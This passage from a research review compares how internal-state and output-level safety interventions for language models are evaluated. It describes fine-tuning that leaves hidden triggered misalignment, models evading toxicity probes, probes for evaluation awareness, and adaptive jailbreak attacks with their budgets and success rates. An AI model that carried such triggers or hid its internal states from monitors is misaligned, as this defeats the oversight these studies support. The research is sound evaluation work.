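### Misalignment that the broad questions miss

A low score for broad misalignment can also mean that the behaviour has become harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt instructed it to write its answer as a Python string. In a related experiment, they used recipes for poisonous fish dishes as the harmful part of the data. The resulting model answered general questions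 normally and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness, but misbehaved on some questions about fishing or the sea.

Inoculation prompting left similar triggers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, hidden among 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the answer format used for those 90, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But when the researchers used the same system prompt at test time, those nine models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. They did so at a substantial rate even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

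Two of Kaczér and colleagues' defences, including the best overall, also mix in ordinary data, so these results bear directly on them. Dubiński and colleagues didn't select their ordinary data the way Kaczér and colleagues did, and they didn't test preventive steering, so it isn't known whether that selection method or preventive steering would leave such triggers. Comparisons of these defences should include prompts that resemble the harmful training data in format or subject, and report the results for those prompts separately.

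### Side effects on refusal

Preventive steering was thought to do little damage because it preserved MMLU accuracy. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding a vector for the same trait at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the change in HarmBench attack success rate from strength 0 to strength 3, and how strongly the trait remained at strength 3, scored out of 100.

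| Trait | Model | Trait score at strength 3 | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 61% → 22% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 77 | 72% → 4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 91% → 6% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 8% → 12% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 76 | 48% → 48% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 on every model. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series and coherence did not fall, so a damage limit based on those two measures would not have detected the change.

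The fall looks like an improvement, but its cause is uncertain. Without steering, attacks succeeded far more often after training on hallucination data than on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals. The vector may have prevented that loss. It may also have made the models refuse more prompts of every kind, which Tang and colleagues can't rule out because they used only XSTest's unsafe prompts and not its safe ones. The models did not refuse everything, since at high strengths Qwen2.5 7B still complied with roughly 25–30% of the unsafe prompts and the 14B model with 37–43%.

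For sycophancy, the safety tests gave inconsistent results. On Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench score did not change, the score on StrongREJECT (another jailbreak test) fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run without confidence intervals, so the smaller changes may be noise.

The audit also tested ordinary run-time steering, but its results can't show whether run-time or preventive steering works better. The researchers applied run-time steering to the original models, whose trait scores started between 4 and 34, and preventive steering to fine-tuned models, whose scores started between 89 and 100, so the two methods had different amounts of the trait to suppress. The researchers also measured refusals only for preventive steering. A matched comparison would start both methods from the same fine-tuned model, tune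 them to reach the same trait score, and set limits for both on harmful compliance, needless refusal and loss of MMLU accuracy.

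## How can one tell whether the intended internal state caused the effect?

An intervention can stay within every damage limit and still work for a different reason than its designers intended. A vector built to reduce sycophancy might make the model give less weight to the user's opinion, or it might just make the model contradict users or say "no" more often. Any of these changes would improve the score on questions where the user is wrong.

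The claim that internal-state interventions generalise further is based on the idea that they act on the model's representation of what matters, such as harmful intent, and so work wherever the model represents it. This explanation fails if the vector acts on something that merely accompanied harmful intent in the training prompts. A developer choosing between two methods may not mind, as long as the winner does well on the held-out tests. But no set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and the explanation is the main reason to expect an advantage in the untested ones.

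Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found signs of such a failure. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with anti-sycophancy vectors and tested them on 64 facts, each paired once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They scored the correct answer both as an answer choice and as a continuation of the text. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four, as one would expect of a model that avoids whatever the user suggests.

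In written answers, by contrast, three human raters found that steered DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right. Qwen hardly changed. So the apparent cause can depend on how one measures the behaviour.

### Control directions

To narrow down the cause, an experimenter can replace the steering vector with control directions that keep some of its properties and remove others.

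| Control | How to build it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Draw a vector at random and rescale it | Any push of this length would do |
| Shuffled labels | Swap the two members of each contrast pair at random, then recompute and rescale the vector | The prompts and the recipe produce the effect, whatever the labels |
| Direction matched on off-target KL | Choose its strength so that it disturbs unrelated prompts equally | Any equally disruptive push would do |
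| Reversed vector | Subtract the vector instead of adding it | Disturbance either way would do |
| Vector for a rival target | Use the same recipe for a competing concept | Any vector built from similar instructions would do |

Reversing the vector is the easiest of these checks, and it can quickly expose a problem. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, hallucination in written answers rose whether it was steered up or down, so those vectors did not give two-way control over the named behaviour in that setting.

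Two vectors built from instructions to reason like different philosophers may share a general effect of following such instructions. A random vector lacks this effect, so it cannot control for it. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) therefore compares each vector with a rival, the vector for the competing framework, and finds the two interchangeable. The comparison removes the shared effect only if that effect is equally strong in both vectors. For an honesty vector, a suitable rival might be a politeness vector built from the same kind of system prompts.

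### Equal length is not equal dose

A vector's length is a poor guide to how strongly it disturbs a model. Later layers may hardly react to a long push in one direction and react sharply to a short push in another. Luo and colleagues therefore measure the dose by *off-target KL*, which is how far the vector shifts the model's token probabilities on unrelated prompts:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta,cv}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

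Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of neutral prompts, $p_\theta$ gives the original model's probabilities, and $p_{\theta,cv}$ gives them after adding the vector $v$ at strength $c$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For small pushes,

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to a push in each direction.

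Two vectors of length 1 can have very different values of $v^\top F v$, such as 0.04 and 0.0004. At strength 2, their off-target KL is then 0.08 and 0.0008, a hundredfold difference. If the random control is the less disruptive vector, the steering vector may outperform it because it disrupts the model much more. The control would need a strength of 20 to match the steering vector's off-target KL.

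Once $\kappa$ is equal, what remains is the direction. If $s$ is the behaviour score and $\nabla s$ is the direction in activation space that raises it fastest, the expected change is

$$\Delta s \approx c\,(\nabla s \cdot v), \qquad \text{where } c \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}}$$

so a vector does well if it moves the behaviour a lot for each unit of disturbance elsewhere. Luo and colleagues searched for the strength that put each direction's $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens of output. They used only neutral prompts for this search, so nobody could tune a control to win or lose.

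Experimenters can also use off-target KL to compare internal-state and output-level methods at the same dose. It requires only the model's output probabilities, so they can compute it for a LoRA update or a safety prompt too. Its value depends on the choice of neutral prompts and the number of tokens. It also counts harmless rewording as disturbance, so it can't replace limits on capability loss.

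*How Far Can You Steer?* shows how much the choice of control matters. It compared each of its 109 frozen settings with 20 control directions of each of three kinds. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, while the average gain for all three kinds of control was close to zero.

| Control | Settings where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
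|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 96% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 72% |

The controls have stronger effects than their near-zero averages suggest, because a shuffled vector is as likely to point against the behaviour as towards it, and large effects in opposite directions cancel out. The percentages are also rough, since there are only 20 controls per setting.

### When a shuffled control resembles the real vector

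In the main experiment in SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues compared one anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B with 960 control directions at matched off-target KL. A third of the controls were random, and another third were random mixtures of the eight main directions in which the model's activations vary. The rest were *sign-randomised*, their term for shuffled labels, since swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference. The real vector raised the non-sycophantic answer's lead over the sycophantic one by 4.23 logits, averaged over 128 questions.

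| Control family (320 each) | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real vector | Corrected p-value | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25% |

The mean effect met the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01 against the first two families of controls but not against the sign-randomised family. Only four controls outperformed the real vector, and all were near-copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93.

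Why would shuffling leave near-copies? In the extreme case, every contrast pair differs by the same vector $d$. Shuffling then gives some multiple of $d$, positive or negative, and rescaling turns this back into $d$ or its exact reverse. Real pairs are less uniform, but the same thing happens in part. With $d_i$ for the difference in pair $i$ and $u$ for the average direction, rescaled to length 1, the spread of the controls' cosines is roughly

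$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. This ratio measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average direction. It came to 0.61 here, against a measured spread of 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce it, because the number of pairs cancels out. For random directions the spread was only 0.014, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

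Braun and colleagues found that steering is more reliable when contrast pairs differ in similar directions. In those cases, the shuffled vectors also most closely resemble the originals, so shuffling is least informative where steering is likely to work best. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the controls' cosines alongside the p-value, which takes no further runs of the model.

The failure against shuffled controls is thus weak evidence against the vector. Its direction does matter, since reversing it at the same dose changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90. But many other directions worked too, so the vector's success against random directions is only weak evidence that it isolates the intended concept. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector produced 73% of its effect on average, those with a cosine near 0.9 produced 97%, and nearly perpendicular ones produced 29%.

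One possible reason is that the vector partly encodes saying "no", since the non-sycophantic answer in the training pairs always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". None of the control families can separate saying "no" from not being sycophantic, but new pairs in which "yes" is the honest answer half the time could.

Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do well on its worst questions, and it failed this test against every family. On seven of the 128 questions, it moved the answer by 1.5 logits or more in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass this test, but passing is possible, since vectors that make a model continue English text in French later met both requirements in Qwen and DeepSeek.

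The cosine analysis came after the main result and covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold for other vectors.

### Llama and Qwen at equal length

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran an equal-length test on two models and got opposite results. Their vectors were meant to make Llama translate English words into Spanish and Qwen put verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. The researchers added the vector and measured how far the correct answer gained on an alternative. They scaled the result so that 1 equals the gain from copying in activations from an unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer.

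In Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.824, and four comparison directions of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.544. Three structured comparison directions scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665, and a random one scored 0.175.

If the researchers had used only the random control, both vectors would have looked specific to their tasks. Two of Qwen's three structured directions came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success is no surprise. The third was the vector for a different task, and it worked at least as well as the right one. Because the researchers matched length, not off-target KL, that vector may have been a stronger intervention. They also tested each model on only one task and in one setting, which they had chosen because steering worked well there.

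Even a specific effect would not show that the vector recreated a state the model normally uses. In Llama, the effective vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts; in Qwen, they were 77 times as long. Shortened to that natural length, they had almost no effect (0.017 and 0.007). Copying the natural activation into only the chosen layer also had no useful effect.

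Shih and colleagues also give an example of an edit that does change a state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped that bit in the activations and left the written text unchanged. On two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit had only pushed the model towards one particular answer.

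Harmful intent has no such known update rule, but a weaker version of the test is possible. An experimenter could add the supposed intent direction while the model processes a harmless request, then check several things that should depend on intent, such as whether the model refuses, how harmful it rates the request and what reason it gives. If only the refusal changes, the direction probably represents refusal rather than harmful intent.

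### Fine-tuning changes internal states too

The fine-tuning data alone can't show whether an output-level method acts on the same internal state as a steering vector or on a different one. ACT and BCT, for example, reached similar sycophancy scores, but training with either one hardly reduced the other's loss, which suggests that they changed the model in different ways.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared how three ways of fine-tuning on outputs change refusal inside Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The three were plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. They found each model's refusal direction by difference of means. They also used *activation patching*, which copies one component's activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one,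 or the reverse, and measures how much refusal changes.

In all three base models, each kind of training shifted the refusal direction. The directions after plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. The components that mattered also changed. In Llama, one attention head worked against refusal after every kind of training, but its effect was −0.33 after plain fine-tuning, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO.

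Many of these differences could just reflect how well each method worked. On the StrongREJECT attacks, the fine-tuned Llama models complied 34%, 7% and 1% of the time, so their internals would probably differ in any case. Qwen offers a better comparison, because two of its versions resisted attacks about equally well:

| Qwen3 8B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Wrongful refusals, XSTest |
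|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35% | 7% | 62% |
| With reasoning | 37% | 4% | 24% |

Patching showed that feed-forward blocks near the top of the network promoted refusal after plain fine-tuning, whereas the one in layer 31 strongly suppressed it after training with reasoning. The two models looked nearly the same on the attack tests but differed on XSTest, though nobody has shown that the difference in components explains the XSTest difference.

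The methods differed in their data as well as their objectives. A stronger model wrote the reasoning for one method, which gave that method more information, and ORPO used a separate set of 11,179 prompts. The measurements are also noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance.

Output training also changed the effect of later steering. Steering Gemma towards refusal at the layers where its refusal direction was largest reduced attack success by 18.8 points in the version trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the plain version. For the reasons given above, equal steering strength may not have been an equal dose in the two versions.

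Comparing how well internal-state and output-level methods generalise therefore requires the same measurements for both. For each finished model, an experimenter can check whether the supposed intent representation changed on held-out prompts, then restore its original value and see whether the behaviour reverts. If restoring it cancels the effect of both methods, both worked at least partly through that state, and any gap in generalisation must come from something else, such as the form or strength of the change. If restoring it cancels only the steering effect, fine-tuning worked through a different mechanism, and the usual explanation becomes more plausible.

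### Why a training probe can't also be the judge

Checking the intent representation usually requires a probe, but the score of a probe that helped to build the intervention is no longer independent evidence. In steering, for example, adding $mv$ to the activations raises the score of a linear probe with weight vector $v$ by $m\lVert v \rVert^2$ at that layer, whether or not any later layer uses the change.

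Training against a probe is less direct but has the same weakness. Suppose a probe with weight vector $w$ reads toxicity from the activations. Training can achieve a perfect score on the probe either by removing the toxic content from the activations or by moving it to a direction perpendicular to $w$, where the probe can't detect it but later layers still can.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), models trained with a penalty from a toxicity probe partly evaded the probe. Models that learned from the probe through preference training kept a readable toxicity signal, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this training had removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the text.

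The internal state should therefore be measured with a new probe, fitted after the intervention to examples that neither method used. This probe also needs validation, because probes pick up accidental features as easily as steering vectors do. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in material the model reads. In the standard test, the probes ranked an attacked conversation above a clean one 99% of the time. This fell to 87% when each attack was compared with a closely matched clean conversation. Adding matched clean examples to the training data raised it to 98%.

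*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A probe trained on one simple contrast labelled ordinary requests as tests when they were formatted like a benchmark and missed casually written tests. Training on pairs that separated format from purpose fixed this.

Even a valid probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so the judge has to be combined with patching and behavioural tests.

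### Test models with planted behaviours

Researchers often plant a bad behaviour in a model and then test whether an intervention removes it, as Kaczér and colleagues did with harmful advice. This gives them a known target, but the way they plant the behaviour can make it unusually easy to find inside the model.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusting the learning rate and amount of data so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to uncover the quirk from the models' activations on unrelated prompts.

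The results varied widely even though the models' behaviour was matched. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models. The rate was 16.3% in *distilled* models, which learned the quirk only by imitating a directly trained model's outputs. It was 10.8% when the quirk was worked into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to try to make training more realistic, had no consistent effect.

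The researchers also tried steering, adding the average difference in activations between the altered model and its original to see whether the quirk would surface in unrelated text. How well this worked again depended on the training method, and models with the quirk built into their original preference training were usually among the hardest to steer into showing it. The researchers did not try to suppress the quirk. A quirk that is easy to reveal by steering may also be easy to suppress, which would favour internal-state methods on models made by narrow fine-tuning, but that remains untested.

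The model's earlier training matters too. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), the same refusal training worked through different components depending on whether the model had been pretrained on a balanced or an imbalanced curriculum, because it mostly reused the components that had mattered before. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) avoids relying on ready-made chat models because their training histories differ. Instead, the researchers taught each model both kinds of refusal under one protocol.

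A comparison of internal-state and output-level methods should therefore use several test models for each behaviour, made in different ways and matched on how often they misbehave before any intervention. At least one should be distilled, and at least one should show a fault that nobody planted, such as ordinary sycophancy. Results for each model should appear separately, since an average could hide the fact that a method works only on the easiest kind. If the budget is tight, adding new ways of planting the behaviour is probably more useful than repeating the same one, because when Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the quirk was about as easy to find as before.

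## What does testing against adaptive attacks add?

The tests described so far use prompts that someone wrote without looking for the weak points of a particular method. They measure *average-case* behaviour, which is how often the model misbehaves on prompts from a stated distribution. An attacker keeps trying until something works, so security depends on *worst-case* behaviour, the most harm that anyone with a given budget can get out of the model. With $P'$ for the held-out prompts, $D$ for a set of harmful requests and $\mathcal{A}_B$ for the attacks that a budget $B$ allows, the two quantities are

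$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P'}[\text{harm}(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst: } \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\text{harm}(a(x))]$$

Two models can have the same failure rate on held-out prompts but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can make them fail. Suppose both misbehave on 1% of held-out prompts. The first fails at random, about once in every hundred answers to any prompt. The second fails on every prompt in one rare format and on no others. Ordinary users see the same failure rate from both. An attacker who discovers the format gets a harmful answer from the second model every time, but would have to ask the first model 69 times for an even chance of getting one.

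### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a new defence

Most published attacks were developed to get round ordinary refusal training, which is an output-level method, so a fixed collection of them tests for the known weaknesses of refusal training. A defence that works differently may have other weaknesses that the collection doesn't test. Such a collection therefore favours less familiar defences, which are usually the internal-state ones.

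An *adaptive attack* reduces the bias because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, and none withstood them. In one part of the study, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

A fixed set of attacks can also favour a defence trained against one of them, so the average result depends on which attacks are included. Zou and colleagues compared representation rerouting, their circuit-breaker method, with a Mistral model trained against one attack. Under that attack, the adversarially trained model fulfilled 7.8% of harmful requests and the rerouted model fulfilled 11.2%, although the rerouted model did far better on average across the set.

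*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows the useful rule of reporting only results from attackers who know the defence, and it names the one defence for which this would have taken too many resources. Zou and colleagues tested probes that stop the model when they detect harmful activations. On Mistral, the better probe let 14.3% of attacks succeed, close to rerouting's 11.2% on the same tests, but Zou and colleagues disclose that the attackers did not know about the probe.

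### Giving every arm the same attacker

| What to match | How a mismatch distorts the result | A fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone who holds the weights can run the model without its steering vector or safety prompt; someone using a chat window can't | Fix one level of access for all arms |
| Knowledge | Attackers know the familiar defence well and the new one hardly at all | Supply equally full documentation, with time to study it |
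| Attempts | More answers give more chances of a harmful one | Cap the answers per request, counting discarded ones |
| Compute | One attempt can cost far more than another | Cap the total, including any helper models |
| Skill | The stronger team makes its target look weaker | Have every team attack every arm, in random order |

Attempts are the easiest to mismatch. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a 2023 paper in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack could draw on 392 answers per request, whereas the older one had a single answer. If each answer has a chance $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ is

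$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success, whereas most published attacks in an earlier study had scored below 60% on that model. Some of the requests were not really harmful, and the judges differed slightly. A comparison of defences should also include repeated requests without an attack, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later try.

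Giving two attacks the same number of attempts can reverse their ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one attack on Vicuna 7B led another by 32 points when it could produce up to 25 answers and the other only one. When each could produce at most five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The five-answer limit also reduced the number of separate searches, which may explain part of the reversal.

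The attackers' motivation is harder to equalise than any of these. People who build a defence have little reason to attack it hard, so supporters of each method should attack the other method.

### Two defences that change places

A single attack success rate is one point on a curve. Suppose that with defence A, every attempt on every request has a 2% chance of success. With defence B, each attempt has a 30% chance of success on a fifth of the requests and no chance on the rest.

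| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests fulfilled, defence A | 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| Requests fulfilled, defence B | 6% | 19% | 20% | 20% |

An evaluator who allows fewer than about 11 attempts will recommend A, and one who allows more will recommend B. The better defence depends on whether the developer expects casual misuse or determined attackers, and on how harmful it would be if attackers succeeded on the fifth of requests that B protects poorly. Real attackers also learn from failures, so their attempts are not independent, and the flat part of B's curve could end abruptly if someone found a way to break B on the remaining requests.

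Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted such curves against the attacker's computation and found two that crossed. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. Under one attack, the original resisted better when the attacker used little computation, but the safety-trained version resisted better when the attacker used more. After ten queries, this attack had succeeded on 98% of requests with the original and 75% with the safety-trained version. An attack that used more computation gave the opposite result, succeeding on 36% of requests with the original and 67% with the safety-trained version, so the evaluator needs a separate curve for each kind of attack.

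In classical security, a system's *work factor* is the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure it as the average computation at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests. Under the attack whose curves crossed, the work factor rose from 31 to 45 trillion operations. Both arms of a comparison should use the same model, because a larger model takes more computation to query. Under the more computationally intensive attack, the work factor rose 20-fold between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, but the larger version has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the rise probably reflects the extra computation per query.

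The results from Ehghaghi and colleagues also show that the choice of output-level baseline can determine which method does better. For successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8B model, the least resource-intensive attack succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training and 90% after reinforcement learning. The same internal-state method could therefore beat the reinforcement learning version and lose to the supervised fine-tuning version. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adapt any of the attacks to a defence. The limit of ten queries is also low.

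### Counting only useful answers

An attack that makes a model babble has not obtained anything harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that attacks which get past refusal also tend to make the model less capable, so many apparent breaches contain little of use. Its scoring method gives credit only for specific, convincing help with the request. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ each rated from 1 to 5, the score is

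$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does garbled text rated lowest on both scales. A vague answer rated 2 on both scores 0.25. An evaluator can report the average score, or count each score above 0.5 as a breach, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues did.

They compared usefulness scoring with keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For one attack, the success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under usefulness scoring. They read 50 of that attack's final answers from one model, and 31 only restated the request. The choice of scoring matters a good deal for the comparison with internal-state methods, because rerouting can make a model produce incoherent text where an output-trained model would refuse politely. Keyword matching would count that text as a successful attack, even though it helps nobody.

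A judge can still make different errors on different arms. If a judge recognises a share $t$ of true breaches and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, a true rate $\alpha$ appears as

$$\text{measured rate} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured rates are 60% for the first system ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$) and 46% for the second ($t = 0.76$, $f = 0.16$). If people label a sample of answers from each arm, the evaluator can estimate $t$ and $f$ for each arm and solve for $\alpha$.

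The more attempts an attack makes on a request, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and each request gets 100 harmless answers, the judge will report a breach on 63% of requests. The answers sampled for checking should therefore include those that the search selected as successes.

Evaluators should report over-refusal beside every attack curve, measured at the same frozen setting and within the same damage limits. Zou and colleagues found that the refusal rate on ordinary user requests rose after rerouting, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 8B. They had used XSTest in training, so it can't serve as a held-out test of their models. Evaluators should also try harmless requests in the same unusual formats as the attacks. Otherwise, a defence that refuses anything oddly formatted will look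 robust, and its over-refusal will go undetected.

### What the 2024 comparisons claimed

Zou and colleagues reported that rerouting reduced compliance by an average of 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3 across attacks they describe as unseen, with little loss of general ability. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of 10, fell from 7.60 to 7.53, while the adversarially trained model scored 6.00.

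The baselines were the original chat models and, for Mistral only, that adversarially trained model, which came from the earlier HarmBench project and was trained on different data. The researchers did not train any comparison model on the circuit-breaker data with an output loss, so the advantage could come from the data. They also chose rerouting's settings using fixed attacks from HarmBench's validation set, so those attacks were not wholly new to the method. In a separate test, they trained on one category of harm at a time and found that protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category.

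*Latent adversarial training* has a different design. During training, an artificial adversary disturbs the model's activations, within a size limit, to make it misbehave, and the model learns to behave well anyway. With $f_\theta$ for the layers before the disturbance $\delta$, $g_\theta$ for those after it and $y$ for the desired answer, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

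In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on inputs for image classification, text classification and text generation. They reported that the latent method usually did better on both novel attacks and clean data. Like preventive steering, this method combines an output-level training signal with a temporary internal edit, so its success would not show that an activation-level signal generalises further.

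In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the disturbances at specific harmful answers. On all but one measure, their Llama 2 7B model matched or beat a model trained by the same adversarial method as Zou and colleagues' baseline. It used less than 1/700 as many training passes. The Llama 3 8B results allow a comparison with plain refusal training on outputs.

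| Llama 3 8B | Mean success of five attacks | MMLU accuracy | Relative training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.8% | 63.8% | – |
| Refusal training | 7.2% | 63.9% | 1 |
| Refusal training with latent and input-embedding adversaries | 2.2% | 61.3% | 9 |

Refusal training alone accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall. The remaining five points can't be attributed to working on internal states alone, because the method in the last row adds disturbances to both the input vectors and later activations, and uses nine times the compute. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated by hand that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge reported were false alarms.

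Later adaptive testing, including Schwinn's, also defeated defences that act on activations.

### Small changes inside the model

Two models that refuse the same prompts may differ in how easily they can be made to comply. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026), Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues proposed testing for this difference by changing a model's activations within a fixed limit. To find out whether ordinary tests would miss the difference, they trained an altered version of each of three small chat models. The altered versions refused as the originals did, but complied when the researchers made one small, known change to the activations at a middle layer.

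The researchers then compared each pair using *static* tests, which only observe the model, and interventions. In one intervention, they searched for a harmful change to the activations at that layer, no larger than 6% of the activations' typical length, without using the known direction. They used a random change of the same size as a control. In another intervention, they fine-tuned the model on harmful answers and counted the steps until it fulfilled 80% of harmful requests. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then for the altered one.

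| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests fulfilled | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| After a targeted internal change | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| After a random change of equal size | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |

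The *Latent Vulnerability Score* in the last row measures how much safety the model loses for a given internal change. If $S$ rates the harmlessness of an answer, $y$ is the normal answer and $y'$ the answer after a change $\delta$, the score for one prompt is

$$\text{LVS} = \frac{\max\big(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0\big)}{\log(1 + \lVert\delta\rVert) + 0.0001}$$

The table gives the median over prompts. A model that is already harmful scores near zero because it has no safety to lose, so the score means little unless the model's normal behaviour is reported with it.

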